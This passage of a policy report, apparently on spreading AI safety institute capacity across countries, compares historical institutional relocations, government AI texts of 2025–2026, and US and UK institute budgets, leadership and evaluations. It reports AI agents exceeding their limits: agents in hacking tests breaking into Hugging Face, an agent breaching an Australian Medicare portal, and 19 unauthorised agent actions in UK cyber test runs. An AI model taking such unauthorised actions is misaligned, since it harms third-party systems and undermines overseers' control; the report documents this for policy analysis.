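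The International Labour Office, which sets international labour standards, also left Geneva that summer. Its director, John Winant, wanted to take it to the United States, but the US government refused. Canada agreed to host it, and about 40 staff moved to McGill University in Montreal, though most of the Geneva staff did not go. The office stayed in Montreal until 1948.

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept a large collection of wheat, barley and other seeds near Aleppo in Syria. By the time civil war forced its staff out, it had sent duplicates of most of the collection to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic. In 2015 ICARDA made the vault's first withdrawal. It planted the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco, rebuilt the collection there, and later sent new duplicates to Svalbard.

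Central European University awarded American degrees in Budapest until Hungary changed its higher education law in April 2017. The university could not reach an agreement with the government, and in 2019 it began teaching those programmes in Vienna. The European Union's highest court ruled against the Hungarian law in October 2020, too late to prevent the move. Legal protection may therefore work too slowly to keep an institution in place.

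RISC-V International maintains an open standard for designing computer processors. It moved its legal seat from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because some members feared that American trade restrictions might cut them off. The move was a precaution, since the US government had not restricted the standard, and it was easy because the standard was already public. But the American companies and engineers who contribute to RISC-V still have to obey American law.

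### The CVE funding scare

In April 2025, security specialists around the world learned how much they depended on a single American contract. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that companies and governments know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme with money from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. On 15 April, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. At the last moment, the agency extended it for 11 months.

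The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, officially launched its own vulnerability database in May. A 2022 directive had already required ENISA to build one, so the launch was less of a quick response than it looked. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre promoted a numbering system called GCVE, in which organisations can issue numbers without a central authority. Some members of the CVE programme's board announced a new foundation to make the programme less dependent on one government, and said they had been planning the foundation for a year.

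Because the American funding continued, none of these alternatives had to replace the CVE programme. The European database was only a partial backup, since it also uses CVE records and would have lost an important source if the programme had stopped. The scare does show that a near miss can speed up preparations, or at least draw attention to them.

### What made relocation work

In these cases, some capacity existed abroad before the shock, and some moved or was created afterward. Only the capacity that existed beforehand is a jurisdictional hedge in the full sense.

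| Case | Already abroad before the shock | Moved or added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| German and Austrian chemists, from 1933 | Universities and chemical companies in the United States and Britain | 52 dismissed chemists in those two countries |
| League of Nations economists, 1940 | Offices, libraries and other economists in Princeton | A small team and its statistical work |
| International Labour Office, 1940 | University buildings in Montreal | About 40 staff |
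| ICARDA, from 2015 | Duplicate seeds in Svalbard | Rebuilt seed banks in Lebanon and Morocco |
| Central European University, 2019 | Little of its own in Vienna | Teaching, staff and students |
| RISC-V International, 2020 | Member companies and engineers in many countries | The legal seat |
| CVE programme, 2025 | A European database under construction | New numbering system and foundation |

ICARDA is the clearest example of preparing in advance. If it had kept its seeds only in Aleppo, no amount of money spent after the war began could have brought back varieties that farmers had stopped growing. Central European University, by contrast, had to create most of what it needed in Vienna, which took more than two years and depended on the wealth of its founder, George Soros.

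Hosts could act quickly when they already had room. Princeton and McGill offered working space within weeks, and their guests needed little more than desks, books and correspondence. A displaced team of model evaluators would also need secure computers, colleagues who understood its work, and a government that wanted the results. Most countries do not yet seem to have an evaluation team that newcomers could join. This also limits what current efforts to recruit researchers from the United States can achieve.

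Early warning helped most when people acted on it. RISC-V International moved before anyone restricted it. CVE users had only a day's notice of a danger that some board members had seen a year earlier. German academics had very little time in 1933, and a group based in Britain later compiled a list of displaced German scholars, with their posts and specialities, to help them find work abroad. Governments could draw up a similar list of safety researchers and potential hosts before a shock, and it would cost little.

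Closed borders kept out even people with rare skills. Moser and colleagues describe how refugees from Germany needed affidavits from American relatives and visas from often unfriendly consulates. After war broke out, the United States also demanded large cash deposits, and barely 10% of the Jews on its waiting lists could qualify. Antisemitism then made it hard to find a job, and the chemical company DuPont rejected Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry. Central European University's move from Hungary to Austria was easier because both countries are in the European Union and its European staff could live in either.

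Outside money often decided whether displaced people could continue their work. The Rockefeller Foundation supported the League's economists, while the Soviet mathematicians received 54 refusals. In Times Higher Education's *Ukraine loses fifth of research capacity after Russian invasion*, the economist Gaétan de Rassenfosse argues that Ukrainian scientists who have left the country need funding so that they stay in science and might one day return. If a researcher reaches safety but takes an unrelated job, the field still loses that person's capacity.

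### Where the comparison with AI safety breaks down

The economic studies count papers, patents and citations, but a safety institute's main product may be none of these. A private report from the UK institute to a developer before a model's release could prevent serious harm without appearing in a journal. A displaced evaluator might publish more from a university post than before but have no influence on any release. Counts of papers and patents would then make the relocation look successful even though the evaluator's original work had stopped.

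The people in these studies were also unusual. The Soviet mathematicians who reached the United States were among the best in their country. Most of the dismissed German chemists left because they could not continue at home, and roughly nine in ten found professional work abroad. Far fewer scientists moved when they could stay. Only about 9% of the Soviet mathematicians emigrated, although their economy had collapsed. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2024) found that about 5% of Ukraine's most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, while the country's output of papers had fallen by about 10%. The 5% figure understates how many would have left, because Ukraine has barred most men of military age from leaving. A safety researcher in London or San Francisco who lost a government job could probably find a well-paid one at a technology company nearby,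 and would have less reason to emigrate than any of these groups.

Histories of relocation also overrepresent institutions that survived. Nazi students looted Magnus Hirschfeld's Institute for Sexual Science in Berlin in May 1933 and burned much of its library. Hirschfeld tried to set up a successor in Paris, but it soon failed. Many smaller groups must have dispersed without leaving enough records to study. The cases here can show what helped some institutions move, but not how likely another institution would be to succeed.

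It is also unclear which country would take in people displaced from AI safety institutions. The United States took in the German chemists, the Soviet mathematicians and the League's economists, and it had a large scientific establishment to absorb them. If the shock came from Washington, displaced people would have to go to countries with smaller scientific establishments, few of which have a frontier AI developer. The First World War is the better parallel for that case, because Germany had been a leading scientific power and its former partners did not quickly replace what they could no longer get from it.

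The time scales also differ. American chemistry took about 20 years to benefit fully from the émigrés, while a safety institute may have days or weeks to test a model before release. More encouragingly, the League of Nations and the International Labour Office resumed work within months, partly because they moved existing teams instead of scattering individuals, though both left most of their organisation behind.

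The most important difference is that a safety institute could not take the leading closed models with it. A mathematician carries theorems in memory, and ICARDA could store seeds in another country because it held them itself. A safety institute can likewise move its software, its written methods and any model whose weights are public. But the developers of the leading closed models own the weights and keep them on computers they control. An evaluator who moved from London to Ottawa would still know how to test such a model but would no longer have permission to do so. The Canadian government would have to negotiate access again, and an American order could block it there just as in London.

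## What official names, mandates and declarations show about countries moving together

How much protection an institute abroad gives depends on the correlation r between countries, which nobody has estimated for safety institutes. Official texts are one possible source of evidence, because they have exact dates and several governments have issued comparable ones since January 2025.

### A record of the texts

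In the table, "away" means a government dropped the word "safety" from a name, or cancelled or delayed a measure against AI risks. "Towards" means it adopted such a measure or called for one. "Mixed" means the text contains some of each. The causes are partly guesses, and another reader might code several rows differently.

| Date | Government | Text | Direction | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
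| 20 and 23 January 2025 | United States | Repeal of President Biden's AI order, then a replacement | Away | Change of president |
| 11 February 2025 | United States, Britain | Refusal to sign the Paris declaration | Away (US), unclear (Britain) | US dislike of regulation; British complaints about the wording |
| 11 February 2025 | European Union | Plan to withdraw the AI liability proposal | Away | Deadlock and worry about competitiveness |
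| 14 February 2025 | Britain | "Safety" becomes "Security" in the institute's name | Mixed | Focus on crime and national security |
| 3 June 2025 | United States | Safety institute becomes CAISI | Mixed | Preference for light regulation |
| June 2025 | G7 | Statement on AI for Prosperity | Away | Interest in growth; US influence |
| 19 November 2025 | European Union | Digital Omnibus proposal | Away | Late technical standards; cost to business |
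| 9 December 2025 | Ten Network members | New name for the International Network | Away in name | Stated focus on measurement |
| 2 June 2026 | United States | Order on AI innovation and security | Towards | Growing hacking ability of models |
| 29 September 2026 | United States | "Super Intelligence" order; CAISI soon becomes CAISSI | Neither | AI's poor public image |
| 29 September 2026 | United States | Voluntary accord with AI companies | Towards | Possibly the summer's incidents |
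| 4 October 2026 | United States | "Super Intelligence Force" | Probably towards | Possibly the summer's incidents |
| 30 November 2026 | Britain | Call for a Manchester Compact | Towards | Fear of AI that improves itself |

Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on the day he took office. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order. In a December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump called the earlier policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

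The Paris declaration is harder to classify. About 60 countries signed it at the end of the AI Action Summit, including China, India and most American allies, among them France, Canada and Japan. The declaration dealt mostly with wider access to AI and with sustainability, so a refusal to sign wasn't necessarily a rejection of safety work. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that Vice President JD Vance used the summit to criticise "hand-wringing about safety". British officials, by contrast, said they refused to sign because the text was vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

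In 2022 the European Commission proposed liability rules that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. It later announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. It adopted that programme the day Vance spoke in Paris, so his speech can't have caused the withdrawal, although earlier American complaints might have contributed.

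The Digital Omnibus was a proposal to simplify several EU digital laws. It would have postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and as late as August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission did not propose to postpone the duties of general-purpose model developers, which had applied since August 2025. The proposal therefore retreated from regulation, but only slightly in the part of the law closest to a safety institute's work.

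### What each renaming added and removed

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus describes this as backpedalling on a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation. The institute gained a team on criminal uses of AI, run jointly with the Home Office, and kept its work on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

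On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release kept "safety" in the American institute's new name and gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If the draft was accurate, officials had settled most of the centre's duties before its name, so the loss of the word "safety" is weak evidence about its work.

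Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the centre stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and continued to test models and write guidance. It was to concentrate on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute had also emphasised watermarks that distinguish AI-generated material from real material, but the announced priorities did not include them. The centre's main new duty was to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", including some rules meant to reduce the AI risks that the institute was set up to address.

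The second American renaming changed even less. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect far beyond human abilities. But *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that SI, under the order, covers exactly the technologies that American law already calls artificial intelligence.

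The next day, NIST edited its general AI page, which is now titled *Super intelligence*. By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name now puts innovation before standards. The visible change to the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is that "SI" has replaced "AI". The mandate still consists of voluntary agreements with developers, tests for the same dangers, assessments of foreign models and opposition to foreign regulation.

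The new term seems to have been chosen for publicity. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes it as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives to change how people see AI. Officials' use of the term is also weak evidence of what they believe, because Trump ordered them to adopt it. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter for saying "AI" during a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights.

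The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping both "safety" and "institutes" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The ten members stayed, and Britain became coordinator. The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the old name, and lists public trust, adoption and new jobs as benefits of evaluation. Testing can serve all of those aims, but members no longer present it mainly as a defence against danger.

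### Retreat or continuity in 2025

Kraus argues that liberal democracies retreated from AI safety together. In 2023, the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct asking developers to test their models for biological threats. Their 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety" and focused mainly on the strain on power grids and the danger of being left out of the technology. NATO published a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the EU's AI rules, and Japan and South Korea passed laws that favoured innovation.

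Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took the opposing view that CAISI continues the institute's core mission under a new name. His comments appear in the group's statement, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson was also asking Congress to give the centre enough money and authority, so he had a reason to stress continuity to Republican lawmakers. But NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* gives his view some independent support. It records that a group testing models for national security risks began with experts from six departments and agencies and had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026.

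Kraus and Carson mostly describe different things. Kraus looks at summits, laws and speeches, where the change of tone is clear, while Carson looks at the duties of one institute. Even Kraus lists exceptions, such as joint testing by several institutes and a cooperation agreement between the Canadian and British institutes.

The British and American governments cut the politically contested part of the field. Kraus notes that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy, and the White House's 2025 action plan proposed removing misinformation and diversity from NIST's guidance on AI risk. Britain's institute dropped bias as a subject four months before the American one changed its name, so a researcher who wanted to study bias at a government institute would have gained little from having one in each country. Neither government stopped testing for cyberattacks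 or biological weapons, so the events of 2025 don't show whether one would have continued if the other had stopped.

### The return of safety language in 2026

The usual account is that governments started paying attention to AI risk again after AI agents misbehaved in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

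In the United States, though, the turn began earlier. On 2 June, Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to measure models' hacking abilities in secret and to design a voluntary scheme for developers to let the government see their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the scheme to create a licensing requirement. Later that month, a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which shares the word "security" with the name of Britain's institute.

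Trump's tone did not change soon after the break-in either. On 14 September, two months later, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He announced the change of term on 22 September (Walker, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, 2026). A week later, he signed the order and unveiled an accord with AI companies.

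TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the accord followed a meeting with the heads of several leading companies. According to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026), Vance presented the accord as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Claire Carter reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Giella notes that the task force has since announced guidance on AI compliance. In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI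 risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). By 4 December he was saying that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and calling for a little care.

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Compact, so far only a diplomatic aim, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British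 AI law.

Australia had its own reason to act after an OpenAI agent breached a government Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Governments seem to have moved back toward safety less closely together than they moved away from it. In February 2025, three governments acted within four days, and by December all ten Network members had accepted a name without "safety". In 2026, six months separated Trump's June order from Burnham's speech, and Trump favours voluntary cooperation with American companies while Burnham wants an agreement among states. The EU had less to reverse because it had kept the AI Act. But the comparison may be unfair because the return to safety is only months old, and a new international agreement takes much longer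 than withdrawing a proposal, which a government can do in a day.

### Why governments moved together

American pressure is the obvious explanation for countries moving together in early 2025. Besides Vance's speech, Kraus points to a presidential order that threatened tariffs against foreign rules harming American companies, and to American lobbying against the EU's AI Act. The same policy is in a safety institute's mandate, since CAISI has a duty to oppose foreign regulation. But that duty concerns rules for companies and doesn't include pressing other governments to close their institutes. American pressure also failed to keep Britain aligned with the US, since Burnham proposed the Compact only 11 days after Trump warned against robust regulation.

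Competition for investment explains more of what happened in Europe, and it began before Trump returned. In 2022, France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. The French AI company Mistral then raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that the costs of the Act could kill the company. By late 2023, France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models. Fear of losing investment gives governments a reason to weaken regulation, but little reason to abandon an institute whose findings aren't binding. It also can't explain why safety language returned, because governments were still competing for investment in 2026.

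Some evidence suggests that governments copy one another. After Britain and the United States founded institutes in 2023, other countries announced their own within about a year. In 2025, though, Britain, the United States and the Network all dropped "safety" but chose different replacements. Britain chose "security", the United States "standards and innovation", and the Network "measurement". "Super Intelligence" was a better test of imitation, because the term had no practical purpose that another government would share. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Burnham's speech still referred to AI two months after Trump's order.

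Governments may also have reacted separately to the same events. Kraus dates the first wave of concern to the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and notes that a strong Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, intensified talk of a race with China in January 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, which probably helps explain why Trump's June order emphasized cybersecurity. The July break-in could explain Burnham's concern with human control, but it explains Trump's statements less well, since he was still dismissing the danger in September. The midterm elections on 3 November and AI's unpopularity may have influenced him as much as the agents did.

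Competition seems to have made Europe ready for the retreat before Washington pushed for it, and events best explain the return. Britain also changed prime minister between the Paris summit and the Compact, so its turn may partly reflect the new prime minister's views.

The effect on a hedge depends on why countries move together. If governments follow Washington, a shock there would spread from country to country, leaving the others some time to prepare. Competition for investment would put pressure on all of them at once, even without an American decision. A shared reaction to a dangerous incident could strengthen institutes in several countries. That would raise the correlation, r, without threatening the hedge, because r rises with shared gains as well as shared losses.

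### How much correlation the texts can establish

If the United States, Britain and the EU had each chosen a direction in 2025 by tossing a coin, all three would have gone the same way a quarter of the time. Their agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that their choices were linked. Statements about causes, such as Vance's speech and the threat of tariffs, provide evidence that a count of three countries can't.

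More texts don't necessarily provide more evidence. The Network's new name reflects one decision, not ten, and the G7 statement is also a single decision. Joint texts also need every member's consent. If one powerful member objects to a word, the others may drop it to keep the group together, even if they still use it at home. The absence of "safety" from a joint text therefore shows only that no member was willing to block agreement over it.

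A proper estimate would need a much longer record. Suppose someone scored American and British texts for every half-year of 2025 and 2026, giving four pairs of scores. If their correlation were 0.5, the standard 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.89 to 0.99, which covers almost every possible value. It would take 16 pairs, or eight years of scores, to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero.

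How well spreading institutions across countries protects them depends on how closely their capacities move together, which even a precise correlation between official texts would not measure. None of the texts in the table closed a safety institute, and a body can lose capacity without any change to its name or mandate. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) suggests as much, reporting that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The correlation between capacities could therefore be higher or lower than the correlation between official texts.

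## What budgets, staffing and published work show in the United States and Britain

Budgets, staff, leaders and published tests measure a safety institute's capacity more directly than its name does. The American and British institutes are useful to compare because both have tested models from the same companies and both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. If the new names had marked a shared retreat, both institutes should have weakened afterwards.

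| | American centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | £60–66 million (about $80–88 million) |
| Technical staff | Few, with recent departures | More than 100 |
| Leadership in late 2026 | Acting director | Director appointed in August |
| Place in government | Commerce Department, with some reporting to the White House | Cabinet Office since July 2026 |
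| Law establishing it | None; a House bill would create one | None |
| Power to demand access to models | None | None |
| Public reports on leading models | Stopped in 2026 | Continuing |

### Budgets and staff

The budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 8 November 2026. The annual accounts of DSIT (2026), then Britain's science department, support that ratio. They list £240 million for the institute over the four financial years from April 2026, or £60 million (about $80 million) a year.

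The AI Security Institute gives a slightly higher figure of £66 million a year on its website. If the two figures count the same things, the institute's funding is due to fall by about 9% before inflation. The Star reported a much larger sum, £360 million, but this must cover several years. Comparing it with one year of American funding makes the gap look six times as wide as it is.

Most of the funding gap between the British and American institutes predates their renaming. Britain gave the Frontier AI Taskforce, its institute's predecessor, £100 million in 2023, while Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. The American centre has about as much money under Trump as it had under Biden. Its troubles in 2026 did not begin with a budget cut, so comparing budgets alone would not have revealed them.

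DSIT counts more than 100 technical staff at the British institute. The Associated Press calls the American centre "tiny" and reports that people have left. If the American centre spent as much per technical employee as the British one, $10 million would pay for about 12. This estimate is rough because the British budget also covers grants and other costs, and the American centre can borrow experts from other agencies through its national security taskforce. The British institute also has extra resources, including priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

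Britain's institute attracts staff despite paying much less than AI companies. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and The Star reports that many of them gave up pay packages worth millions. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, is an American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His choice shows that a foreign institute can attract American talent even if no American institute has closed, though one recruit doesn't establish a trend.

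### Leaders and legal standing

In April 2026, the Trump administration hired a director for the American centre and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has since also served as the centre's acting director.

Control also began to move away from the Commerce Department that spring. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. By October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under the two men. A White House official blamed "coordination problems" with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the new reporting arrangement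 was informal.

The British institute has not been especially stable either, with three heads in about a year. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim head in autumn 2025. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director.

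On 22 July, eight days after DSIT published its accounts, the new prime minister, Burnham, broke up DSIT, the institute's parent department. The UK government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government (*Machinery of Government changes*). The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake that would make coordination harder. There are some signs of disruption. On 7 September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

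Both institutes changed leaders and moved closer to the centre of government within a few months, for unrelated reasons. The British one kept working and publishing. With more than 100 technical staff and a four-year budget, it could probably cope with losing a director more easily than a small centre.

Neither institute has a law of its own to protect it. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the American centre one. The bill would:

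- establish the centre within NIST and require the Commerce Department to appoint a director within three months;
- authorise $20 million a year for the financial years 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money separately;
- let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts on special terms, paying them as much as the vice president's official salary;
- allow it to share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries the law treats as adversaries;
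- expire five years after becoming law.

Even if the centre's budget doubled, it would still be only about a quarter of Britain's. The bill also does much more to protect the centre's existence than to ensure that it shares its findings. The director could choose whether to publish an evaluation, so a future administration could obey the law and publish nothing. The director also could not release a company's information without its consent. Testing would remain voluntary, and the centre would have no power to regulate.

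The legal debate in Britain is about whether companies should have to let the institute test their models. They now do so voluntarily, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that only legislation could require it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, has called for a regulator that could demand access for testing and set conditions for a model's release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law.

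Such a law might not help much in a political shock. Britain could penalise a company for selling an untested model to British customers, but a company facing conflicting orders from London and Washington might delay its British release. Neither the institute nor the British public would then have access to the model.

### Published evaluations and Inspect

In late 2024, the two institutes published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American institute kept publishing after it was renamed in June 2025. That autumn, it released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found lagged American models in performance and security. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) records that the American institute had recently issued draft guidance on automated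 testing for public comment.

About a year after the centre was renamed, it stopped publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. On 10 June 2026, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told it to stop. By August, members of Congress were asking why. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so there is no official explanation. OpenAI, whose models the centre evaluates, had meanwhile asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

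Besides its evaluation of Mythos, the British institute has published a *Frontier AI Trends Report* on what the most advanced systems can do in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. In spring 2026, it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled human, who would usually need 20 hours.

Some of the institute's publications describe its own mishaps, which an organisation that only wanted good publicity would have an obvious reason to keep quiet. In 122 runs of a cybersecurity test between 25 and 28 July, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no resulting harm outside the test.

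Even so, the British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's answer that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what share of new models the institute sees before release, which would be one of the best measures of its capacity.

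The institute says its work with companies gives it privileged access to their development methods, but the Star reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train the leading models. Companies may share some methods and withhold others, but a tester that doesn't know how a company trained a model is less likely to find a weakness that training introduced.

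The institute's most widely shared product is Inspect, its free software for testing models. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to a model, and a rule for scoring the results. The software logs each run. A second team can repeat the test on another model without rebuilding it, or read the log to check whether a low score reflects a real limit or a broken tool.

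According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Because the code is public, they could keep using and modifying it even if Britain closed its institute. But they would lose the engineers who maintain it, as well as any dangerous test material that the institute keeps secret.

### Secret testing in the United States

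The end of public reports could mean that the American government is testing less, or only that it is disclosing less. Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, made the testing of models' hacking abilities secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic intelligence agency, decides which models meet a classified threshold and so fall under the order's early-access scheme. The "trusted partners" that receive these models after the government include companies running critical infrastructure.

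The government seems to have put at least part of this into practice. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* on 3 August that officials had settled the details of the tests and were about to discuss them with AI companies. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). Later that month, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them, which suggests that those agencies were reviewing models or expected to soon.

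American testing may therefore have grown while the centre's public work shrank. The NSA has far more money and technical staff than a $10 million office, and it can use secret knowledge of real computer systems to test a model. Reuters also reports that the centre has a role in the new framework, so some of its staff may be doing similar work out of public view.

More cybersecurity testing would not make up for every loss, though, because the centre's mandate also covers biological and chemical weapons, while the order's classified tests cover only hacking. In July, NIST launched another project, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas using exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). This suggests NIST can still run evaluations, but not that it tests unreleased models for the most serious dangers.

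The centre has probably lost capacity, because it has lost staff and two directors. American capacity as a whole could have risen or fallen, and budgets can't show which because the government does not publish what it spends on the classified tests.

Either way, the loss of openness matters to institutes in other countries. They can reuse a public method or compare their own results with a public report, but a secret NSA test helps them only if the American government shares it. Close allies such as Britain may receive some results through intelligence channels, but Kenya, a member of the International Network without that kind of relationship, probably would not.

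Secrecy can also make the tests worse. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests. This would add independent scrutiny without revealing how to carry out an attack, though it would do little for foreign institutes. The British institute publishes some findings and withholds dangerous details, which suggests that some results can be shared safely.

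### Whether closeness to the White House could help

Some people argue that reporting to the White House could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money, because it would be closer to the president, according to the Associated Press. Officials deciding whether a new model is safe to release can easily overlook a small office deep inside the Commerce Department, and the "coordination problems" that the White House official mentioned may have been of this kind. The House bill addresses this weakness by giving the director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and a direct line to the National Security Council, while keeping the centre inside NIST.

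Britain provides some support for the argument. The institute lists backing from the prime minister's office among its resources, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advised Keir Starmer on AI when he was prime minister. Those ties did not stop the institute from publishing. They may have helped it get funding, and companies may take a tester more seriously when its findings reach the prime minister.

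Critics of the American arrangement fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. The Associated Press gives no example of this, and the reported order to stop publishing came months before the plan to move officials. But the order suggests that the administration could control what the centre published even when it was inside the Commerce Department. Moving closer to the White House would give the centre little new protection against such an order, and would leave fewer people between political advisers and test results.

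No more money had followed by November 2026. The $20 million in the House bill would come from Congress and go to a centre inside NIST. A better position would also last only as long as the president's interest. Support from a leader who cares about AI risk brings an institute quick gains, but a successor can withdraw it unilaterally.

### American functions that Britain took over

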